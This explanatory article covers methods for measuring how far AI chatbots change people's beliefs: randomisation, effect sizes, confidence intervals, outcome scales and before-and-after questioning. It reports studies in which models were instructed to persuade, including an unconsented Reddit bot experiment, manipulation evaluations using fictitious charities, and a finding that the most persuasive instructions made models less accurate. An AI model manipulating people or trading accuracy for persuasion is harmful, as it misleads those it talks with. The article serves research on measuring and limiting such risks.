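# Measuring AI persuasion in experiments with people

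## How an AI persuasion experiment works

AI persuasion experiments test whether text from an AI system changes what people believe. The systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The participants are mostly adults who take paid surveys online. Some read AI-generated text meant to persuade them of a position, others do not, and everyone answers the same question about that position. The result is the difference between the two groups' answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports results from this kind of experiment with 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues.

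### One participant from start to finish

Nadia, an invented participant, is in a study that follows that routine closely. She begins with a short writing task that screens out careless entrants. She then reads on a consent form that she may talk with an AI model, and agrees to take part. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes the criticism of a University of Zurich team that skipped the consent step and ran an AI bot on a popular Reddit forum without asking its users.

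Nadia gives her age, education and politics, and the computer picks a statement for her to rate, "Towns should lower their speed limit to 20 miles an hour." She rates her agreement at 35 on a scale from 0 to 100, and this is her first belief rating. (Real studies often ask two or three similar questions and average the answers.) She also types a sentence or two explaining her answer.

The computer then randomly assigns her to the group that talks with a persuading AI. The researchers have instructed the model to persuade her to support the lower limit, but she can't see those instructions. The simplest instruction in the *Levers* study was "Be as persuasive as you can". Other versions were to present many facts, tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

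Researchers also have to decide which side the AI takes. In the *Levers* study the side was fixed in advance, so some people heard arguments for what they already believed. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, instead chose the side based on each person's starting score. The model argued for a higher score with anyone who started below 40, for a lower score with anyone who started above 60, and in a randomly chosen direction with everyone in between. They then reversed the scale for everyone the AI had argued toward a lower score, so that a positive number always meant movement toward the AI's side.

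Nadia and the AI take turns typing. She can leave after two exchanges, and the chat closes after ten. People tend to stay longer than they have to. In the *Levers* study, the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes, although participants were paid the same if they left after two exchanges.

She then answers the speed-limit question again, this time with 50. She explains why her answer changed, rates the conversation, and reads a debriefing that tells her what the study was about. Debriefing matters more when the researchers have made things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study that used fictitious charities, investment funds and food supplements with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The debriefing included a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

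### From ratings to an effect

Nadia moved 15 points, but she might have moved a little just from thinking about speed limits twice. So other participants have a control conversation, in which they chat with an AI about something unrelated. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used cats versus dogs as one of its control topics. Here are invented ratings for ten people, five in each group, with both groups starting from identical ratings to simplify the arithmetic.

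| First rating (one person in each group) | Second rating, persuading AI | Second rating, control conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45 | 20 |
| 35 (Nadia, in the persuading-AI group) | 50 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 75 | 60 |
| 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Mean: 48 | Mean: 60 | Mean: 50 |

The first group rose by 12 points on average and the control group by 2. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups at the end, 60 − 50 = 10 points. Subtracting the two changes, 12 − 2, gives the same 10, because both groups started at 48. Real groups never start exactly level, so researchers usually fit an equation:

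second rating = a + b × (first rating) + c × (1 if the AI tried to persuade, 0 if not)

The number c is the persuasive effect. Including the first rating also makes the estimate more precise.

Dividing the effect by the spread of people's answers expresses it in standard deviation (SD) units. The control group's second ratings lie −30, −10, 10, 10 and 20 points from their mean of 50. The squares of those distances add up to 1,600. Dividing that by 4, one less than the number of people, gives 400, and the square root of 400 is the SD, 20 points. The effect is therefore 10 / 20 = 0.5 SD. Papers often report this number as Cohen's d, or as Hedges' g after a small correction for sample size.

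The conversion matters because studies use different scales, and the same result can sound large or small depending on the scale. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The effect was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 SD. When they counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a "yes" vote and every other answer as a "no", the same conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled earlier experiments, had to calculate SD units from each study's summary statistics because none had reported them.

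The size of an effect in standard deviations (SD) depends on how much people's answers vary. A 10-point shift is 0.5 SD when the SD is 20 points, and 0.8 SD when it is 12.5. Costello and colleagues study conspiracy beliefs and include only people whose first rating is 50 or higher, which removes the bottom half of the scale from the starting ratings. The same shift in points can look much larger in such a study than in one open to everybody, depending on which SD the researcher divides by, so it helps to check the shift in points too.

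### How much of it is luck

In random assignment, researchers use chance alone to choose which participants encounter the persuading AI. With enough people, the groups are similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, measured or not. Any difference between the groups at the end of the experiment must therefore come from the treatment or from luck.

People who quit after being assigned to a group can bias the comparison, for instance if the persuading AI annoys some participants and they leave. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, in which between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants quit after assignment. In two of the experiments, dropout differed between groups. The researchers therefore estimated how much the missing participants could have distorted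 AI's lead over the humans, and found that AI was still ahead after accounting for this.

The standard error describes the luck that remains: it is the typical amount by which an estimate would wander if researchers repeated the study with new people. For a difference between two groups it is

standard error = √(SD₁² / n₁ + SD₂² / n₂)

where n is the number of people in each group. In the invented table the SDs are about 16 and 20 with five people per group, which gives a standard error of 11.5 points. A 95% confidence interval runs roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For Nadia's study it stretches from about −13 to 33 points, so ten people have shown nothing. With 500 people in each group and the same spread, the standard error would fall to 1.15 and the interval would narrow to between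 7.7 and 12.3.

Published intervals can be read the same way. Velez and colleagues report an effect of 0.36 SD, with a standard error of 0.027 and an interval from 0.305 to 0.412. Hackenburg and Wagner's team found that AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the intervals account only for chance. A badly worded question or an odd comparison group can still produce a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

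Preregistration keeps researchers from trying twenty analyses and reporting the one that happens to look best. Before collecting data, they file a dated plan that names the main outcome and the analysis. The 21-percentage-point figure above came from an analysis that Velez and colleagues added afterwards and labelled as such, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the comparisons they had planned.

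### Fixed text and live conversation

Nadia had a live conversation, whereas many earlier studies showed people a fixed text. Fixed text has the advantage that the researcher knows exactly which words each participant read. In a live study, the researchers control the model and its instructions, while every participant reads something different.

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a fixed-text study published in April 2024 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, paired claims with written arguments and measured how far readers' views shifted. Each new generation of Claude produced more persuasive arguments than the last, and those from the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, showed no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness from arguments written by people. In June 2024, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* found that making models still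 larger would add little to the persuasiveness of fixed messages. It also cited research in which short, untargeted messages had moved people as much as more elaborate approaches, so the evidence did not yet show that live chat was worth the extra effort.

In a study before *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. The AI then responded to their particular reasons over several rounds. The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, unusually large for this kind of research. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, a replication, Dollman (2025) called the original study an important methodological advance in a field that had relied mostly on static materials.

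To measure how much the conversation itself adds, the *Levers* study gave some participants a 200-word message from the same model instead. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. *Just the Facts* suggests that conversation is not always necessary. Costello and colleagues replaced the dialogue with a single message written for the individual participant and still found the reduction in conspiracy belief.

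The two results are consistent if much of conversation's advantage comes from giving people more material, better aimed at their own reasons. A 200-word text supplies far less of this material than nine minutes of chat. This explanation is only plausible, because the results also concern different topics, political opinions in one case and factual beliefs in the other. Conversations differ from short texts in length, tailoring and back-and-forth, so a study that compares the two cannot separate the effects of these differences.

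### Who runs the studies and what they do with the numbers

University researchers run many AI persuasion experiments, often to learn why persuasion works or how to weaken it. Orchinik and Rand, for example, showed some participants a short warning that developers and users can instruct a chatbot to persuade. The warning cut the change in belief by about half.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, worked with several universities on the *Levers* study. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* presents the research as a way to identify the real risks before anyone designs safeguards and standards. It also acknowledges that there is little evidence so far of people using AI models for malicious persuasion at scale.

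AI companies use results from these experiments when they decide whether to release a model. Before launching Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind ran a study with 610 participants, some of whom talked with a model instructed to persuade them while the rest read flashcards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares the results with an "alert threshold", set low enough to warn that a model may be approaching a dangerous capability. The new model outperformed the flashcards on most measures, showed no significant difference from its predecessor, and stayed well below the threshold. A study of a few hundred people can easily miss a modest difference between two models, so the new model and its predecessor may still differ. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation among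 the capabilities to watch. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that the company was publishing its study materials for others to use, and cautioned that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

Having a model score the arguments would avoid the expense of recruiting people. Anthropic tried this in 2024, but the automated scores did not correlate well with human judgments. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this result.

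### Choices that can change the answer

Nadia's study could have produced a different result with the same AI if, for example, it had asked a different question. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both people's opinions and whether they signed real petitions, and found that the effects on opinions did not track the effects on signing. Ranking chatbots by how far they shift opinion may therefore be useless for predicting which ones will get more people to sign.

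Results also depend on when the effect is measured and on the comparison group. An effect that is clear a minute after the chat may have shrunk a month later. Akbulut and colleagues compared their AI with cards that also favored one side, so they measured what the AI adds to one-sided reading rather than its effect compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats.

Experiments need to measure certainty separately. Costello and colleagues ask people how confident they are that a statement is true, on a scale where 50 is labelled "Uncertain". A fall from 90 to 60 may therefore mean that a person still believes the claim but is less sure of it. Checking accuracy can also change how we judge a model. In the *Levers* study, the instruction that was most effective at persuading people also made the most persuasive models less accurate.

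The setting may matter most. Velez and colleagues also gave people a chatbot for everyday use and had it slip in arguments about basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

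## What counts as a change of mind

Researchers asked Nadia whether she agreed with a policy. They could have asked what she believes about road deaths, which speed limit she would choose, or whether she would sign a petition. These invented questions cover the main kinds of outcome measured in AI persuasion studies.

| What researchers measure | A question for Nadia |
|---|---|
| Belief in a factual statement | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that a 20 mph limit reduces deaths on town roads?" |
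| Attitude to a policy | "Towns should lower their speed limit to 20 miles an hour." (0 = strongly disagree, 100 = strongly agree) |
| Choice between options | "Which limit would you choose for your town: 20, 25 or 30?" |
| Behaviour | "Would you like to sign this petition to your council?" (Researchers record whether she signs.) |

Persuading someone of a fact may not change their view of a related policy. An AI could convince Nadia that a lower speed limit saves lives, and she could still oppose it because her bus to work would take longer.

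Choice questions suit topics where people hold one of several competing views. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants picked an answer to a question about a common economic misconception. ChatGPT then spent three rounds arguing for the view most academic economists hold, and participants answered again. The researchers recorded who had switched to the economists' answer.

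Behaviour is harder to measure than belief, so fewer studies measure it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted real donations to Save the Children. An easier substitute is to have people write a pretend social media post, which can give a different result from a belief rating. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. Neither side had a consistent advantage in changing average belief, but arguing against the theory had a large effect on the posts participants wrote afterwards, while arguing for it had little.

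Some studies ask participants how persuasive they think a message is. This is further from measuring a change of mind, because someone can admire an argument without changing their view. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* lists this outcome, "perceived message effectiveness", alongside attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the experiments it pooled.

### Sliders, averages and yes-or-no answers

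A slider that runs from 0 to 100 can register a small movement, such as Nadia's from 35 to 50, but a coarser scale can't record it exactly. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), the slider had only six positions (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100), with no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. Nadia would have had to round 35 to 20 or 40, and 50 to 40 or 60, so her 15-point move could have been recorded as 0, 20 or 40 points. These rounding errors partly cancel across a large sample, but they make individual changes hard to interpret.

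The slider's starting position matters too. Dollman analysed ratings from visitors to DebunkBot, a public website where people can discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI. Its slider started at 50, and 3% of visitors gave 50 both before and after the conversation. Some were probably unsure both times, and others may have just clicked through.

The most common pair of answers on DebunkBot was 100 before and 100 after, given by 9% of visitors. Someone who starts at 100 can't go higher, so an AI arguing for more belief would seem to have no effect on them, however good its case. This is a ceiling effect, and the equivalent at the bottom of the scale is a floor effect. Researchers can reduce both by choosing participants or arguments that leave room for movement. For instance, Costello and Pelrine's team used conspiracy theories that participants were uncertain about, so belief could go either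 way. Orchinik and Rand's rule of arguing for a lower score with anyone who started above 60 also leaves room for movement.

Asking several questions and averaging the answers reduces the random error in any one of them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, averaged three questions about a policy, each on a 0–100 scale, before and after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also used three in the *Levers* study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90. Alpha measures how closely answers to several questions agree, and 1 is perfect agreement. For three equally good questions,

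alpha = 3r / (1 + 2r)

where r is the correlation between any two of them. An alpha of 0.90 therefore means that r is 0.75. Under the same assumptions, 75% of the variation in answers to one question reflects real differences between people, and for the average of all three the figure is 90%. The remainder is noise, which widens the spread of answers and so shrinks an effect expressed in SD units:

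measured effect = true effect × √(share of variation that is real)

A true effect of 0.50 SD would be measured as 0.43 SD with one question and 0.47 SD with three, although the effect in points would be the same on average. This shrinkage in SD units is one form of attenuation, in which a measured effect is smaller than another design would give.

Reducing a scale to yes or no loses much more information. The second ratings of the ten invented people in Nadia's study gave a persuasive effect of 10 points. If the researchers count only ratings above 50 as support for the lower limit, two of the five people who talked with the persuading AI now support it, compared with three of the five in the control group, so the effect is minus 20 percentage points. If they also count ratings of exactly 50, Nadia and one other person in her group become supporters. Their group's total rises to four while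 the control group's stays at three, and the effect is plus 20 percentage points.

In a large study the sign would rarely flip like this, but splitting the answers into two groups would still lose information. Suppose answers follow a bell curve and a researcher splits them at the midpoint. A small shift of d standard deviations (SDs) then moves a fraction of about 0.40 × d of the participants from one group to the other. Yes-or-no answers that split evenly have an SD of 0.5, so the effect shrinks from d to about 0.40d / 0.5 = 0.80d SDs. The study now needs about 1 / 0.80², or 1.6, times as many people to measure the effect equally well.

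Real answers seldom follow a bell curve, so conversions that assume one can be wrong. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reported an effect of 0.36 SD from one open conversation. On a bell curve, that would be about 14 percentage points, but the paper reported 21. The conversion depends on how many people are close to the cutoff between one side and the other.

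Reducing a scale to two categories can also change which AI appears more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had several chatbots argue against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers had planned in advance to reduce those answers to two categories to make the results easier to interpret. On the full scale, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in the first experiment. With two categories, its effect was 12.7 percentage points, larger than GPT-4.1's 11.7. That gap is smaller than the 1.1-point standard error of each figure, so neither ranking of these two models deserves much trust.

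A percentage is still worth reporting because it is easy to picture and referendums are decided by yes-or-no votes. But researchers can calculate it later from answers on a full scale, and they can't recover those answers if they only ask for yes or no.

### One set of answers, several headline numbers

The best-known AI persuasion studies are about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo condensed each participant's chosen theory, and their reasons for believing it, into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true, from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). They then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with the model, which argued against the theory with some participants and discussed a neutral topic with the rest. Afterwards,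 everyone rated the same sentence again.

In the first of two experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed the theory than in the control group. They also described this result as a 21% decrease in belief, an effect of 1.15 SD, and the share of participants who ended below the midpoint of the scale, which was 27.4% in the discussion group and 2.4% in the control group.

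Those exact figures need some caution, though the main finding looks sound. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The team reported that its corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026 it added corrected data to the public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The corrected data cover 748 people in one experiment and 1,346 in the other, and the main result is still a reduction in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students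 had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

Study 1 of *Just the Facts*, from November 2026, repeated the procedure. Costello and colleagues gave 333 people the original kind of dialogue, which they call the baseline treatment, and gave others altered versions. In the baseline group, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. Every number in this table comes from the same 333 pairs of ratings.

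| Way of expressing the result | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fall | 80.5 − 69.6 | 10.9 points |
| Relative fall | 10.9 / 80.5 | 13.5% |
| SD units, using the SD of the first ratings | 10.9 / 15.6 | 0.70 SD |
| SD units, using the average of the SDs before and after | 10.9 / 20.1 | 0.54 SD |
| Share ending below 50, among those who began above 50 | 52 / 315 | 16.5% |
| Share ending below 50, among everyone | 62 / 333 | 18.6% |

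The two SD figures differ because ratings were more spread out after the conversation (SD 24.6) than before it (SD 15.6). The entry requirement of 50 or higher had kept the first ratings close together, but afterwards some people had moved a long way and others hardly at all. Costello and colleagues used the average SD, which gives the smaller figure.

Eighteen people began at exactly 50, and ten of them ended below it, which required moving only one point. Without them, the share who switched sides is 16.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.8% to 21.0%.

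All six figures measure change over time. Study 1 had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so we can't tell how much of that change persuasion caused. In Study 2, though, the fall in such a group was only 1.4 points.

The mean and the share of switchers can diverge much more than they do here. For example, two AIs might each try to raise 100 people's support for the 20 mph limit. AI A raises everyone's rating by 5 points, while AI B raises ten people's ratings by 50 points and has no effect on the other 90. Nobody's rating would have changed without the AI.

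| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 5 points | 5 points |
| Share crossing 50 if everyone starts at 40 | 0% | 10% |
| Share crossing 50 if everyone starts at 48 | 100% | 10% |

The share of people who cross the midpoint distinguishes these AIs, while the mean change does not. But that share makes AI A look ineffective in one town and highly effective in another, even though A moved everyone by 5 points in both. Readers need both the mean and the spread of individual changes to see what happened.

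In a study by Costello and colleagues, AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories. The average effects were similar in both directions, but arguing against a theory produced more large changes in belief. This difference is relevant to anyone worried about a small number of people becoming firm believers.

Changes in individual ratings also include random variation. Among DebunkBot's visitors, 61% gave a lower rating after the conversation, 23% gave the same one and 17% gave a higher one. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many would have given a higher rating anyway, so these figures don't show that the AI backfired on 17% of visitors.

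### Who writes the statement

Researchers wrote the sentence that Nadia rated. In the conspiracy dialogues, an AI writes a sentence for each participant to rate, because every participant brings a different theory. This lets researchers study the theory a person believes, even if it isn't on a standard list.

Suppose a participant says that NASA faked the moon landings and mentions that the flag seemed to wave. The AI might give him this statement to rate: "NASA faked the moon landings, as the waving flag shows." During the conversation he learns that a horizontal rod held the flag out. He lowers his rating from 90 to 60 because he no longer accepts the part about the flag, but he is still just as sure that NASA faked the landings. The study would record a 30-point fall in conspiracy belief, although he had given up only one piece of evidence.

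As a partial check, the 2024 paper by Costello and colleagues looked at 303 participants whose theory closely matched an item on a standard questionnaire, using their ratings of the item's fixed wording instead of the AI's sentence. Belief still fell, by 12.0 points relative to the control group, with an interval from 7.5 to 16.6. The drop for the whole sample was larger, at 16.8 points, but the wording isn't necessarily the reason for the difference, because people who believe well-known theories may differ from the rest.

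*Just the Facts* tested the procedure by random assignment. In the Abstracted Summary arm (164 people), Costello and colleagues told the summarising AI to leave out the specific evidence a participant had cited, unless it was integral to the theory. The conversation stayed the same.

Participants normally elaborate on their evidence for a belief just before they first rate it. Doing so might strengthen the belief or expose gaps in it, and either would alter the baseline for measuring change. To avoid this, the 137 people in the Belief-First Rating arm rated a sentence based only on their opening answer, and elaborated afterwards.

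| | Mean fall in points (95% interval) | Difference from baseline in points (95% interval) | Difference the study had 80% power to detect | Began above 50, ended below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | – | – | 16.5% |
| Abstracted Summary | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | 2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) | 6.0 points | 19.0% |
| Belief-First Rating | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) | 5.9 points | 20.3% |

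A positive difference means that ratings fell more than in the baseline group, after adjusting for first ratings. The intervals around the differences are credible intervals, and each has a 95% probability of containing the true difference if the statistical model is right.

If people had mostly been conceding the evidence in the sentence, removing that evidence should have made the fall smaller. The estimated fall was larger instead, though chance could explain the difference. Rating first made little difference either. The average first rating in the Belief-First arm was 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the baseline group, and chance could explain that gap too. The Belief-First arm also had the smallest mean fall in the table and the largest share of people switching sides, so even here the order of the arms depends on which measure is treated as the main one.

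How reassuring this is depends on statistical power, the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The standard error for Abstracted Summary was 2.13 points, so the true difference would have to be about 6.0 points, or 55% of the baseline fall of 10.9 points. If the evidence in the sentence accounted for 3 of those points, the study would probably have missed it. The study did detect one large difference. The fall was 7.2 points smaller when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

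The results make it very unlikely that either feature of the procedure produced most of the effect. Costello and colleagues estimate that the fall in belief was 120% of the baseline fall with Abstracted Summary (interval 87% to 165%) and 93% with Belief-First Rating (interval 60% to 135%). Rating belief after elaborating could therefore account for as much as 40% of the measured change, although the best estimate is about 7%.

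They also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factors favour "no difference" by 5.3 to 1 for Abstracted Summary and by 8.8 to 1 for Belief-First Rating. These ratios overstate the evidence because the competing hypothesis allowed for differences with an SD of 20 points, almost twice the baseline fall, and so put much of its probability on implausibly large values. When the researchers halved that SD to 10 points, the ratios dropped to about 2.6 and 4.7.

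Neither arm completely removed the factor it targeted. The standard instructions already told the summarising AI not to focus on a participant's evidence, so Abstracted Summary only made an existing rule stricter. The opening question asked people for their reasons as well as their theory, so participants in the Belief-First arm had explained themselves a little before rating anything. No arm combined the two changes. Both arms also relied on participants answering sincerely.

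## Asking the same question before and after

Nadia's hypothetical study found an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 11.5, so the effect could have come from persuasion or luck. The standard error was calculated from only the second ratings, which varied mostly because the ten people already disagreed about speed limits before any of them opened a chat.

Researchers can use the first ratings to remove that older disagreement. Ratings changed by 20, 15, 0, 15 and 10 points among the five people who talked with the persuading AI, and by −5, 5, 10, 0 and 0 in the control group. The difference between the average changes is still 10 points. But the changes have SDs of only 7.6 and 5.7, compared with about 16 and 20 for the second ratings, so the same formula now gives a standard error of 4.2. Real survey takers are less consistent than these ten people, so a first rating helps less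 in practice.

### How much precision a first rating adds

Suppose researchers split N people equally between two groups, and ratings have the same standard deviation, s, before and after. The correlation between a person's two ratings, r, is 1 if the first rating predicts the second perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help predict it. The variance of the estimated effect, which is its standard error squared, depends on how researchers use the first rating.

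A post-only analysis doesn't use people's earlier answers. With N/2 people in each group, the standard-error formula used for Nadia's study gives a variance of 2s²/N + 2s²/N, or 4s²/N.

A change-score analysis subtracts each person's first rating from their second. The variance of one person's change is s² + s² − 2rs², or 2s²(1 − r). Substituting this for s² in the post-only formula gives 8s²(1 − r)/N.

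Researchers can also adjust for the first rating, using the equation given earlier for Nadia's study. The first rating predicts a share r² of the variance in the second ratings, leaving s²(1 − r²) unexplained, so the variance of the estimated effect is 4s²(1 − r²)/N.

Here are the standard errors for 1,000 people and an SD of 20 points.

| Analysis | Variance of the effect | Standard error if r = 0.8 | Standard error if r = 0.4 |
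|---|---|---|---|
| Post-only | 4s²/N | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Change scores | 8s²(1 − r)/N | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Adjusting for the first rating | 4s²(1 − r²)/N | 0.76 | 1.16 |

When the first and second ratings correlate at r = 0.8, a study that adjusts for the first rating needs 360 people to match the precision of a post-only study of 1,000, and one that uses change scores needs 400. At r = 0.4, adjusting requires 840 people and change scores require 1,200. Change scores and post-only ratings require the same number of people when 8(1 − r) equals 4, at r = 0.5. Below that, subtracting the first rating adds more noise than it removes.

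Adjusting avoids the problem because it subtracts only a fraction (b in the equation) of the first rating. Under these assumptions b equals r, so the first rating gets little weight when it is a weak predictor. In a large sample, adjusting is never less precise than either alternative, which is a good reason to prefer it.

The quality of the question limits r. If nobody's view changed and the noise in the two measurements was independent, r would equal the share of variation that comes from real differences between people. In the earlier example, that share was 0.75 for one question and 0.90 for an average of three. Adjusting would then cut the standard error by 34% with one question and by 56% with three.

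### What the first question might do to people

Rating speed limits at the start could affect how Nadia responds to the AI. It might make her think about the topic, so she enters the conversation with arguments ready (priming). Having typed 35, she might feel awkward typing 70 ten minutes later (consistency pressure). Or, when she sees the question again, she might guess that the researchers hope for a change and adjust her answer to please them (a demand effect).

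Consistency pressure would shrink the measured effect, demand effects would usually enlarge it, and priming could do either. The control group also answers the question beforehand, so any influence this has equally on both groups' second ratings cancels out. The concern is that answering beforehand changes how people react to persuasion, which would not cancel out because only the treatment group encounters any.

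These fears kept many survey researchers using post-only designs until Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared them directly with repeated-question designs in six studies. The repeated-question designs tended to give the same results, with much better precision. By January 2025, at least 88 original studies had cited the paper to justify asking twice, according to Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*.

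Jordan and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison, with 13,163 US adults from three survey panels. AmeriSpeak recruits its members by random sampling, while people sign up for Prolific and Lucid themselves. Every participant took part in six short experiments. The researchers randomly selected two of the six to use a post-only design, and the other four asked a question twice.

Three of the experiments resemble AI persuasion studies in that one group saw some information and another saw something else or nothing. The table gives their effects converted to a 0–100 scale, with the post-only result first and the pre-post result second.

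| Information | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid is about 1% of the US federal budget | 8.9 → 6.5 | 11.1 → 6.8 | 6.3 → 5.6 |
| Democrats favour importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans oppose it (effect on the gap between the parties) | 12.5 → 5.5 | 9.6 → 7.2 | 11.0 → 7.7 |
| A benefit of genetically modified organisms, compared with a possible harm | 16.2 → 12.9 | 18.0 → 16.2 | 14.4 → 12.4 |

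All nine effects are smaller in the pre-post design. The other three experiments changed the wording of a question, for example from "welfare" to "assistance to the poor", and each person in the repeated design answered both versions. Seven of their nine effects were also smaller in that design. Both exceptions came from a question about how far away a methadone clinic would be, and on Prolific that effect was 12.6 points instead of 7.1.

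Combining all 18 results, Jordan and colleagues estimate that asking twice reduces the effect by 20.0%, with an interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. Simply averaging the 18 effects gives about the same reduction, from 11.8 points in the post-only design to 9.4 in the repeated one. Only three of the nine differences in the table are statistically significant on their own, so six smaller studies could easily have missed the pattern.

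With equal sample sizes, asking twice cut the standard error by a median of 49.4%, and by at least 31.1% in every case. The median for the three information experiments was 41.0%, which corresponds to an r of about 0.81 by the formula above. This second median is the better guide for a study with a separate control group.

*Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, by contrast, tested two predictions. People might stick to their first answer, which would make effects smaller, or they might welcome a chance to revise it, which would make effects larger. Two survey experiments supported the second prediction. The effect of asking twice may therefore depend on the task, and the 20% is best treated as an average over six experiments. A later version of the work by Jordan and colleagues, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments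 in Survey Research*, again reports consistently smaller effects. It recommends asking twice in "many" applications, whereas the earlier version's title used "most".

### How far apart the two questions should be

Researchers commonly put the two questions as far apart as they can, hoping people will forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues varied the distance at random, from no items in between to about 20, and found that the shrinkage was slightly worse when the questions were far apart, the opposite of what they expected. Each additional item lowered the measured effect by 1.2% to 1.4% of its average size.

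They consider this negligible, although ten extra items would add up to 12% to 14%, which is not trivial next to an overall shrinkage of 20%. The cause is also unclear, because people with a long gap between the two questions also went through more of the other experiments in between. The results give no reason to avoid asking twice in a short survey. But they don't show what happens when the ratings are days apart, since most people finished the whole survey in 5 to 10 minutes, about as long as an average conversation in the *Levers* study.

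Experience with surveys made little difference to the shrinkage, which was similar in AmeriSpeak and Prolific members. The typical AmeriSpeak member had taken two online surveys in the past month, while the typical Prolific member had taken dozens. This matters for AI persuasion studies because they often rely on people who take surveys regularly.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

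If consistency pressure works through memory, people should have some idea of whether their answer has changed. Jordan and colleagues checked this by asking people, after the second rating, whether their support had gone up, gone down or stayed about the same since earlier in the survey. They collected 26,333 answers.

About 70% of the pairs of ratings were identical, and in 81% of those cases people correctly said that their view had stayed about the same. Of the people whose ratings had changed, only 39% reported the change correctly, while 50% said nothing had changed and 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. Some of these mismatches may be reasonable, since a person can move one step on a scale and still feel that their view is "about the same". Still, many people evidently don't remember their first answer well enough to repeat it on purpose.

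Asking twice shrank the effect by 54% among people who described their own change accurately and by 2% among everyone else. Jordan and colleagues point out a flaw in treating this difference as evidence that remembering the first answer causes the shrinkage. Someone who clicks "about the same" without thinking will usually be right in the control group, where few ratings move, but will more often be wrong in the treated group. Keeping only the accurate people therefore removes many of those whom the treatment moved, so the effect would look smaller among those who remain even if memory played no part.

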